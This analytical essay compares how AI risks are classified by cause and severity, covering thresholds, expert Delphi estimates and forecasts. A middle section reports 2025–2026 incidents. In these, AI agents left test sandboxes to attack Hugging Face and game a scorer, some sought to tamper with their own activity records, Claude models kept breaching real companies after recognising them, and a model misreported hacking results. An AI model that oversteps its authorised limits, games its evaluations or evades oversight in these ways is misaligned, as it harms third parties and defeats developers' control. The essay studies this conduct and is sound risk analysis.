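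Not everyone needs to use the same threshold for a catastrophe. A lawmaker may want developers to take precautions against an attack that kills 100 people, while a researcher comparing threats to civilisation can reasonably ignore it. But anyone who reports the probability of a catastrophe should state the threshold they used.

### Can one scale hold deaths, money and democracy?

Even with agreed thresholds, an analyst has to compare harms of different kinds. Suppose an official can prevent only one of the following:

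- A faulty medical AI system kills 60 people.
- An AI-assisted cyberattack destroys $2 billion of property but hurts nobody.
- A ruler uses AI surveillance to abolish elections for ten years in a country of 10 million people, without killing anyone.

MIL-STD-882E and SB 53 set a separate threshold for each kind of harm, so different kinds don't have to be added together. SB 53's thresholds are 50 casualties or more than $1 billion of property damage. Under either document's thresholds, the deaths and the cyberattack are both catastrophic, but the abolition of elections is not, because it involves neither deaths nor property damage.

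Such thresholds still imply an exchange rate between harm to people and money. MIL-STD-882E puts one death in the same category as a loss of $10 million. Dividing SB 53's $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured. The rate may be unintended, but an official who treats everything just above the threshold as equally bad is using it. Separate thresholds also miss combinations of harms. An attack that killed 40 people and did $900 million of damage would fall below both of SB 53's limits, though it is plausibly worse than one that seriously injured 51 people and damaged nothing.

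The official could convert everything to money instead. At $10 million per death, the medical errors cost $600 million, which is less than the cyberattack. Preventing the deaths would come first only if each death counted for more than about $33 million ($2 billion ÷ 60). Abolishing elections takes away 100 million person-years of democratic rule (10 million people × 10 years). That loss is larger than the loss from the cyberattack if a year of democracy is worth more than $20 to each person ($2 billion ÷ 100 million).

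This calculation is useful even though nobody knows v, because the official only has to decide whether a year of democracy is worth more than $20 to the average citizen. Most people would probably say it is. On that basis, protecting the elections should come before protecting the property.

The method faces serious objections. What people would pay depends on what they can afford, so a vote would seem to be worth less in a poor country than in a rich one. Many people also believe that no payment could make up for losing a basic right. National totals hide how the loss is distributed. For example, a ruler who no longer has to win elections may leave most people alone and imprison a minority.

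Adding harms together can also count the same damage more than once. Hoffmann and Frase describe a system the Dutch tax authority used that wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. It pushed households into debt, a tangible harm, and treated a second nationality as a risk factor, an intangible one. If the discrimination caused some of the debt, an analyst adding up the cost of each harm would have to avoid counting that debt twice. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) warns that direct and indirect effects are harder to tell apart than they first appear.

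The official cannot avoid comparing the harms, because choosing any of the three gives it priority over the others. Bostrom holds that we have to specify a standard of evaluation before we can judge how serious a risk is. The official can still record deaths, money and lost rights separately, as Kaplan and Garrick's vector of damage allows, and apply weights only when a decision requires a ranking. Trying several sets of weights would show which parts of the ranking stay the same. In this example, protecting the elections comes first for almost any plausible value of v, but the order of the deaths and the cyberattack depends on the weight given to a death.

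Harms with the same severity label are not necessarily equally bad. On MIT's tracker, both a physical harm and a harm to privacy can be "catastrophic", the top level in each category. An analyst who averaged levels across categories would be assuming that each level is equally severe in every category.

### Suffering without death, and minds that are not human

A scale based on deaths and money works badly for futures in which the victims stay alive. Grey and Segerie describe suffering risks, or s-risks, in which the future contains far more suffering than all of human history, perhaps among trillions of sentient beings. A count of deaths would be zero if none of those beings died, and it would rise if they did, even though their deaths would end their suffering.

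Bostrom's grid does better, because its crushing column includes a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. But it puts endless torment and painless extinction in the same cell. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that, under some theories of value, some conditions are much worse than death, and that one could add a "hellish" column for them, but he does not pursue the idea. Adding the column would change priorities substantially, since extinction would no longer be the worst possible outcome. A policy that made extinction less likely could then do more harm than good if it made a hellish future more likely.

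Grey and Segerie treat s-risks as a special class of existential risk, but that classification depends on whose lives count. They suggest that future civilisations might make trillions of artificial minds work in terrible conditions, or accidentally create suffering beings in detailed simulations. Humans could prosper in such a world, so someone who considered only harm to humans would not see a catastrophe.

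Harm to AI systems raises a smaller version of the same difficulty. Slattery and colleagues include the mistreatment of possibly sentient AI systems in their Repository, but the practical scales have no obvious place for it. Hoffmann and Frase count products among the things that can suffer harm, so an analyst could record damage to an AI system as damage to property. But a company that makes money from a suffering system has lost no property, so the analyst would have nothing to record. Bostrom, by contrast, defines humanity as intelligent life originating on Earth, and his largest estimates count simulated human brains as lives. If artificial minds count equally and eventually become numerous enough, what happens to them could matter more than anything that happens to biological humans.

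Including AI systems in a measure of severity would require a way to count them. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a model, and an analyst thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model can suffer. The expected number of copies that can suffer is 1,000, but because the copies share the same design, the true number is probably either zero or a million. It is also unclear whether a million identical copies in the same distress count as a million victims or one, and whether a system that runs ten times as fast as a human brain suffers for ten hours in every hour. Excluding AI systems avoids these questions, but it assigns zero weight to any suffering they may experience.

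## How do the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 fit the categories?

Writers on AI risk have mostly illustrated their categories with invented cases. Three real attacks on computer systems are a harder test of those categories, because the published accounts describe what people asked the AI systems to do and what the systems did.

In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its AI model Claude to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' messages and written reasoning for two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, in *Brief independent investigation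 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Later in July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during tests that should have had no internet connection.

| | Espionage campaign | Attack on Hugging Face | Claude breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave what instruction | Hackers chose the targets and told Claude to break in and collect intelligence | OpenAI told its agents to attack assigned test programs, each through one specified weakness | Anthropic told Claude to find hidden data in a simulated network, and wrongly said that there was no internet access |
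| What the system did beyond it | Little, though it exaggerated some results and invented others | Agents set up a message board, left the test environment and attacked outside systems | Claude attacked real organisations, mostly taking them for part of the exercise |
| What the developer got wrong | Safeguards did not stop the campaign before some intrusions succeeded | Staff missed or misjudged warnings from May onwards, and training had rewarded similar behaviour | Anthropic and its testing partner did not check that the machines were offline or monitor the tests closely enough |
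| What harm followed | A handful of successful intrusions among roughly 30 targets, with theft of data | Agents ran commands on 41 servers and took credentials, private data and four code repositories | Claude took credentials, reached several hundred rows of company data and ran harmful software on 15 systems |
| How it could have been worse | The group could have used its access for sabotage | Agents could have deleted systems or altered software that other people rely on | The harmful software could have reached far more machines |

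### A campaign that people directed

The espionage campaign is misuse under almost any definition, since the users meant to do harm and Anthropic did not want them to. The hackers also made the important decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, and decided which data to take. Claude did 80 to 90% of the practical work between those decisions. In one sequence, it worked for one to four hours before an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

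The share of the work that Claude did affects the severity of the incident but not its classification. A group that can delegate most of its work can attack more organisations at once, but the hackers would have had the same purpose if Claude had done only 20% of the work.

Claude also sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret it had discovered, so the hackers had to check its results. These errors occurred within a case of misuse and probably reduced the harm. A more reliable model would have helped the attackers more, which is consistent with Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument about aligned systems.

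Anthropic is the only source for almost all of this. It could see only the hackers' use of Claude, and it named no victims. It estimated Claude's share of the work from the speed and volume of activity. An error in that estimate would change how impressive the campaign looks, but the case would still count as misuse.

### Agents that recognised they were out of bounds

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a given weakness in a program. The instructions ruled out other methods. Some of the tasks seem to be impossible. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

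About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly hoped to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers the test asked for, but they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking Hugging Face by submitting the answers they had.

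That false belief doesn't make the attack a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense, which depends on whether the agents recognised that they were acting against the developer's intent. Many did. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found similar statements in several runs and no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. They searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, so it is strong evidence that such recognition was common but not that every agent had it. In July, before their investigation, Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents may not have considered the work cheating.

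OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Agents began leaving one another messages in May, and later that month an internal team saw the messages and forbidden internet access. In late June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. It fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

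Its training methods contributed too. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds behaviour became more frequent during at least one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack.

OpenAI describes the attack as "an outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages between agents. Each of these had appeared earlier in OpenAI's research, though the combination may be rare. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access inside OpenAI.

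### Three Claude models in the same situation

In Anthropic's tests, Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told that the network was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environments. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered real systems. These six runs involved three models, which responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

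- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real, and in all four it continued.
- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded harmful software to a public registry. Its early reasoning noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
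- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault lay in how people had set up the tests. It argues that the models were following instructions under a false belief that Anthropic had given them. This argument is persuasive for the research model but less so for Opus 4.7. Anthropic writes that whenever a model recognised a real system and kept going, it had assumed the system was part of the challenge. But Anthropic describes that reasoning in only two of the four Opus 4.7 runs. The other two look more like misalignment, and Anthropic has not explained them.

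### The label depends on the test

OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases can each have several labels, depending on what the analyst asks.

If the test is *what the system knew*, the attack on Hugging Face is misalignment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) agrees, calling the agents' actions misaligned with their assigned tasks. In the Claude breaches, the research model made a mistake and corrected it, but only after the break-in. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising the facts, which is misalignment unless it sincerely believed the real company was a permitted target. Mythos 5 is the hardest to classify because it did not believe it was doing harm, although it had evidence that it was and explained that evidence away. Shah and colleagues' broad definition counts harm as misalignment if the system could in principle have predicted it, so Mythos 5's breach probably qualifies.

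If the test is the *user's intent*, the differences between the models do not affect the classification. The users were the companies' own researchers, who asked for attacks on test targets and did not want anyone to attack a real organisation. Both cases are therefore accidents, or mistakes in the everyday sense. This test separates them from the espionage campaign, but it cannot distinguish an agent that knows it is exceeding its instructions from one that does not.

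If the test is the *developer's care*, both cases are organisational failures. OpenAI restarted its tests even though agents had just taken over one of its systems, and Anthropic gave its models false information without checking it. The espionage campaign could also count as a failure of care if Anthropic should have detected it sooner, but Anthropic's report gives too little detail to judge.

These labels are compatible, since OpenAI's agents acted against its intent and OpenAI was careless in letting them. Calling the attack only "misalignment" would leave out the ignored alarm, and calling it only an "organisational failure" would leave out the hundreds of agents that joined it, many of which recognised it as forbidden. An analyst who has room for only one label should at least state the criterion used to choose it. A developer may prefer the operational explanation even when it is only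 partly true, because a badly configured test is easier to fix than a model that ignores its limits.

### Realised and potential severity

*Realised severity* is the harm an incident caused. *Potential severity* is the harm it could plausibly have caused if a particular fact had been different. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, an incident is one path through an event tree, and potential severity concerns the other paths from the same starting point.

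All three cases did modest harm compared with the catastrophes discussed earlier. The companies' accounts describe stolen data, compromised systems and repair work, but no deaths or injuries. Luck is part of the reason, especially at Hugging Face. Agents there went from running commands on one server to administrator-level access in several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

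Analysts estimating an incident's potential severity have to name the fact that could have been different, because otherwise they can imagine any incident ending in disaster. In the Hugging Face incident, at least two facts could have been different. One agent obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It did neither, citing ethical risks, but continued to explore the network. Another agent changed a private code repository and proposed adding the change to the main version. The proposal was closed without taking effect. If the altered code had gone into use, it might have harmed people who rely on Hugging Face's services.

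It is uncertain whether other agents would have done such things. At least one refused to join the attack, but it involved more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when it began. According to The Decoder, METR had proposed that such investigations examine whether agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The scope that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on did not include that question.

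The Claude breaches had less potential to become severe. The registry's security system removed Mythos 5's software after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 systems. At that rate, the software would have run on 360 systems in a day. But automated scanners were among the first to install it, and ordinary programmers had little reason to, so the number might have been much lower. A worse outcome would probably have required Claude to tamper with software that people already used.

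The espionage campaign's targets included chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a group that wanted to cause physical damage could have used the same kind of access more destructively. Knowing the cause of an incident therefore helps analysts estimate its potential severity, because they know what to vary. For misuse, they can ask what else the people might have wanted. For the Hugging Face attack, they can ask what else the agents might have been willing to do, and for a badly configured test, what else the system could have reached.

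An analyst needs to consider both realised and potential severity. Realised severity is the harm victims must recover from, and it is the only measure investigators can check against records. But an analyst who used it alone would class the Hugging Face attack with ordinary thefts of data and credentials, and would miss what the attack revealed about large groups of agents. Considering only potential severity would mean giving an alarming near miss the same weight as a disaster.

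Neither measure shows how likely a repeat is. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and controls used in its public products could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If that result holds, a similar attack is much less likely in ordinary use, but it would be no less harmful if it happened.

### How databases record cause and severity

Incident databases have to reduce incidents like these to a few labels. The OECD's incident monitor has one entry for the Claude breaches, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The entry's summary, marked as AI-generated, attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments, and its explanation calls them a malfunction of the AI systems. "Malfunction" therefore covers both Anthropic's error and the conduct of three models, including the one that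 continued after recognising that its target was real.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker grades the severity of incidents and also classifies them with Slattery and colleagues' Causal Taxonomy. In that taxonomy, the espionage campaign would be human, intentional and after deployment. The Hugging Face attack would be AI, intentional and before deployment, because an AI system pursuing a goal can count as intentional. The Claude breaches would probably be unintentional and before deployment, but a coder could record the entity as "AI" because AI carried out the attack or as "human" because people left the machines online. A coder who reads only the title of Anthropic's report, which calls the espionage "AI-orchestrated", might also record the wrong entity for that campaign.

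Both testing cases happened before deployment, the stage to which Slattery and colleagues assigned the fewest risks.

Databases also differ in what they count as one incident. Anthropic counts three incidents in six test runs, while the OECD's entry combines them into one. A chart of incidents per month could therefore rise or fall because of a decision about grouping. It would also omit any breach that nobody noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic discovered only in August.

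### Do coders agree?

If two people would give the same incident different labels, the totals in a database say as much about the coders as about AI. A common measure of how far independent coders agree beyond chance is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

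Suppose two coders grade 100 incidents, and each calls 90 of them minor and 10 severe. They agree on 83 minor incidents and 3 severe ones, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.86. Coders who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the incidents, on average. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Severe incidents matter most, and the coders agree on only 3 of the 17 that either called severe. Kappa can easily be this low despite high agreement in databases where most incidents are minor.

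There is little evidence on how well people agree when classifying incidents. CSET's annotators often disagreed about intangible harm. MIT claims that its language model matches experts as closely as they match one another, but this is reassuring only if the experts agree well. Even people who agree about severity might still disagree about cause, which often depends on what a system recognised or a person intended.

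The Hugging Face investigation shows how difficult that judgement can be, even with access to the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days on OpenAI's premises, so they had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. Using strict criteria, it found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria, which also counted some other forms of tampering with the scorer.

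The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for another review, the model replied that the first might have *overstated* the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

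The two main reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to find solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues used a language model to classify a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly wanting to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or records of other agents' work. Wijk and colleagues warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the classifications carefully. Either motive would make the attack a case of misalignment, so that broad label is safer than a more detailed one.

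## How severe do experts expect each kind of AI risk to be?

Analysts depend on expert judgement for harms that have not happened yet, because records of past incidents contain little information about them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham and colleagues, collects such judgements for each of the 24 subdomains in Slattery and colleagues' Repository. The 272 participants, from 37 countries, estimated how much harm each risk would do by 2030.

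### Three rounds of ratings

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This can clear up disagreements that come from misunderstanding, and anonymity makes it harder for prominent people to sway the rest. The first round was in September 2025. In the later rounds, in October and November, participants saw charts of the earlier answers along with other experts' comments, and could revise their own answers. A total of 214 participants completed all three rounds.

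Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions to qualify. They rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each was "to occur from [Risk Name] over the next 5 years". They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new safeguards specific to AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which these groups make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

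The levels cover ten areas of harm. The table shows three, and the others are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, and privacy.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
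| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy, or permanent authoritarian rule |

Harm in a single area is enough to count as catastrophic on this scale, so a 20% chance of catastrophe is not a 20% chance of a million deaths. The financial threshold of $100 billion is also much easier to reach than the threshold of a million deaths. Together they imply a value of $100,000 per death, a hundredth of the rate implied by the US military's safety standard. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a similar mismatch for democracy, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to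 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The top level includes everything from a $100 billion loss to extinction, so the ratings do not distinguish catastrophic from existential harm.

The financial scale doesn't cover losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. In an earlier draft, catastrophic losses began at $10 billion, but six experts who tested the survey thought this was too low, and some kinds of damage already exceed it every year. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion but kept the upper limit of the "severe" level at $10 billion. They say that a sixth level would have made the task harder without adding much precision. But they could have closed the gap without adding a level by extending "severe" to $100 billion.

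### The highest-rated risks

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual. The table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
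| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, not whether such experts are right. The intervals overlap so much that the order of the first four risks means little.

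Experts gave similar chances of catastrophe to risks with different causes. They put the chance at 21% for cyberattacks and weapons (misuse), 18% for concentration of power (which can arise structurally), and about 17% for AI pursuing its own goals (misalignment). These figures are for the rubric's catastrophic level, so misalignment could still be much more likely than the others to end in extinction.

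The experts expected pragmatic mitigations to reduce the severity of every risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. With those mitigations, they still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for three risks in the table, as well as for environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The chance was at least 5% for every risk.

The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by 10 percentage points, as much as the estimate for dangerous capabilities, although it started lower. One expert thought that developers could reduce competition fairly easily, for instance by policing one another through a jointly owned insurance company. Another expected little change in the concentration of power, because pragmatic mitigations target safety rather than competition and antitrust cases move slowly. Saeri and colleagues warn that larger falls do not prove that a risk is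 easier to reduce, because safeguards may already be on their way and a risk that starts high has further to fall.

The experts also had different safeguards in mind. For dangerous capabilities, one expert imagined controls on computing power and compulsory tests before release. For loss of human agency, another imagined labels showing where content came from and screens offering users a choice. Part of the difference between the ratings for the two risks could therefore come from how the experts interpreted "pragmatic".

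In a separate question, all participants, including those who had not rated a risk's severity, chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Cyberattacks and weapons came first, with 26.8%, and concentration of power second, with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked 20th by severity. One expert who chose it feared a silent loss of judgement that would be extremely difficult to reverse, a kind of loss for which the severity scale has no area.

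### Who is exposed and who should act

Participants also rated how vulnerable seven groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for addressing it. They considered users and the wider public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Across most risks, they judged information, finance and national security to be the most vulnerable sectors.

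Some disagreements about responsibility resemble the disputes over causes described earlier. One expert compared AI to a knife, arguing that if we blame the manufacturer for stabbings, we will end up with blunt knives while attackers switch to clubs. Another thought it a mistake to hold regulators responsible for AI risks, since nobody holds judges responsible for crimes. Saeri and colleagues describe such disagreements as largely normative, so more data about AI would not settle them.

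### An average can hide a catastrophe

Experts gave false information and dangerous capabilities almost the same mean severity (3.44 and 3.49), but they gave dangerous capabilities a much higher chance of catastrophe (21.5%, compared with 12.8% for false information). They also gave misalignment a higher chance of catastrophe (about 17%) than false information, although false information is in the top five by mean severity and misalignment is not.

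MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the mean is calculated by multiplying each level's number by its probability and adding the results. Two hypothetical risks show what the mean can conceal.

| Level | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | 5% | 0% |
| 2. Minor | 15% | 10% |
| 3. Substantial | 30% | 45% |
| 4. Severe | 30% | 35% |
| 5. Catastrophic | 20% | 10% |
| Mean severity | 3.45 | 3.45 |

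A is twice as likely as B to cause a catastrophe, but B makes up the difference in the mean because it is less likely to cause only minor harm or none. The mean treats every step on the scale as equal, so moving from a minor injury to a serious one counts as much as moving from thousands of deaths to millions. If we replace each level with the smallest financial loss it covers, A's expected loss is about $20 billion and B's is about $10 billion, with nearly all of each coming from the top level.

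MIT FutureTech's chart plots the mean against the combined chance of substantial, severe or catastrophic harm. This does not solve the problem, because the combined chance is 80% for A and 90% for B, so a reader would conclude that B was the more urgent risk.

The mean is even less informative for a risk that will probably cause no harm but could cause an enormous amount. One participant thought there was a more than 99.999% chance that the mistreatment of AI systems would be no problem at all, but that otherwise it might involve far more suffering than all factory farming. On the five-point scale, that forecast has a mean of about 1.00, the lowest possible score. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts because the scale doesn't cover harm to AI systems and the experts interpreted the question differently.

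### Why the probabilities do not add up

Eighteen chances of at least 10% add up to at least 180%, which cannot be a probability. A more careful analyst might assume that the risks are independent and that each has exactly a 10% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

But if all 18 entries described the same event, the chance would be only 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated. For instance, slower AI progress than expected would make both an engineered pandemic and a loss of control less likely. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) also warns against combining the ratings into one figure. If the ratings are consistent, the overall chance must be at least 21.5%, the highest single figure, but how much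 higher it is cannot be worked out from them.

The entries can overlap heavily. Suppose a company racing its competitors releases a model without testing it properly, and the regulator has no power to stop it. A group then uses the model to help design a pathogen and starts a pandemic that kills 2 million people. This one catastrophe fits competitive dynamics (16.6%), governance failure (about 14%), dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and cyberattacks and weapons (21.0%). Those figures would add up to about 73% even if every expert had the same pandemic in mind.

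The list also mixes causes with capabilities and amplifiers, and experts treated the amplifiers differently. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency only a low chance of harm, reasoning that its consequences belong under other risks. The first expert counted all the damage a condition contributes to, while the second mostly counted the damage it does by itself. An average of both kinds of answer is hard to interpret.

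Saeri and colleagues are inconsistent about the overlap. In describing their method, they write that the 24 risks were meant to be mutually exclusive, which mattered because experts had to rate clearly distinct risks. Elsewhere they say that an AI-assisted bioweapon plausibly belongs in two of the categories. The overlap also weakens an argument by their co-author Neil Thompson, whom MIT Sloan quotes as finding it "incredibly worrisome" that so many areas reach 10%. The number may be high partly because the same disasters are counted in several areas.

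### What the experts thought they were rating

Some participants appear to have understood the catastrophic level very differently from others. In several comments, participants put the financial threshold at $20 billion *a year*, presumably because that adds up to $100 billion over five years. One participant commented that AI-assisted scams have already passed that threshold. An expert who reads the question this way can give a high chance of catastrophe without expecting anything worse than what is already happening, while another may be imagining a single disaster.

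It is also unclear whether benefits should offset losses. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 were out of work for a year, their lost wages would reach the catastrophic threshold even if society as a whole were flourishing. Another asked what AI should be compared with. For example, a formula that overestimates kidney function in some patients can keep them from getting transplants, but it may be wrong to blame the formula for every resulting death if the alternative is a blood test their insurance will not cover.

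The choice of participants probably pushed the estimates upwards. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. People who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks and to volunteer for a survey about them. Participants also rated only the risks they specialised in, which may have strengthened the effect. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their participants had no track record as forecasters.

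Experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. The published chances are means, so a worried minority could have raised them considerably. For example, if eight experts say 5% and two say 80%, the mean is 20%, but the median, the middle answer, is 5%.

Experts disagree about misalignment partly because they picture it happening in different ways. One participant expected many narrow systems, each pursuing a goal such as profit or user engagement, and therefore put more weight on moderate harm. The same expert reasoned that the outcome would be closer to all or nothing with a single superintelligent system. Another expected that by 2030 AI agents would reliably complete software tasks that take a human 40 to 80 hours, enough for a misaligned agent to carry out sustained attacks on infrastructure. Both answered before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so they could not take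 it into account.

### A tournament with a higher threshold

Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with figures from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose standard, since it would count an estimate of 10% as consistent with a platform's figure of 1%.

Forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament are much lower. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Some were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Saeri and colleagues say forecasts of this kind range from 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe from AI by 2030. Even the top of that range is about one-sixtieth of their own figure for dangerous capabilities.

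Much of the gap could come from how the two studies defined a catastrophe. The threshold was about 800 million deaths in the tournament, compared with 1 million in the Delphi study, and the tournament did not count financial losses. The same person could therefore give a high figure in the Delphi study and a low one in the tournament without contradicting themselves.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports median forecasts of catastrophe and extinction by 2100 from all causes, not only AI. The experts gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction, while the superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. Both groups answered the same questions, so the threshold cannot explain this difference. If the same pattern holds for shorter periods, a Delphi study of superforecasters would have produced lower numbers. Those numbers would not necessarily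 be more accurate, since superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions, and forecasting unprecedented disasters is a different task.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) found large disagreements between the groups and very little convergence, although the organisers had hoped that discussion and prizes would bring them together, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts. In a later project, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics and worried forecasters each spent between 25 and 100 hours on the question of AI risk. The typical pair still differed by 22.7 percentage points on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Learning the answer to one of the most informative questions that will be settled by 2030 should narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points.

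These forecasts cover AI as a whole, so they do not show whether sceptics and worried forecasters disagree more about misalignment than about misuse. The Delphi study does distinguish causes, but its top severity level includes both extinction and a $100 billion loss. So neither source gives separate probabilities of existential harm from misuse, misalignment and structural risk.

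## How are causes and severity combined into an estimate of risk?

An analyst can estimate the risk from each cause separately by combining an estimate of how often that cause leads to a harmful event with an estimate of the share of those events that pass some threshold of severity. The following example uses invented numbers and a threshold of 1,000 deaths.

| | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
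| Harmful events a year | 20 attempts × 5% that succeed = 1 | 0.1 |
| Share that pass the threshold | 2% | 20% |
| Threshold events a year | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Successful misuse is ten times as common as misalignment here, but each cause leads to a threshold event once in 50 years on average. Together they lead to 0.04 a year, or 0.2 in five years. If the events are independent and their rates stay constant, the chance of at least one threshold event in t years is

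1 − e^(−λt),

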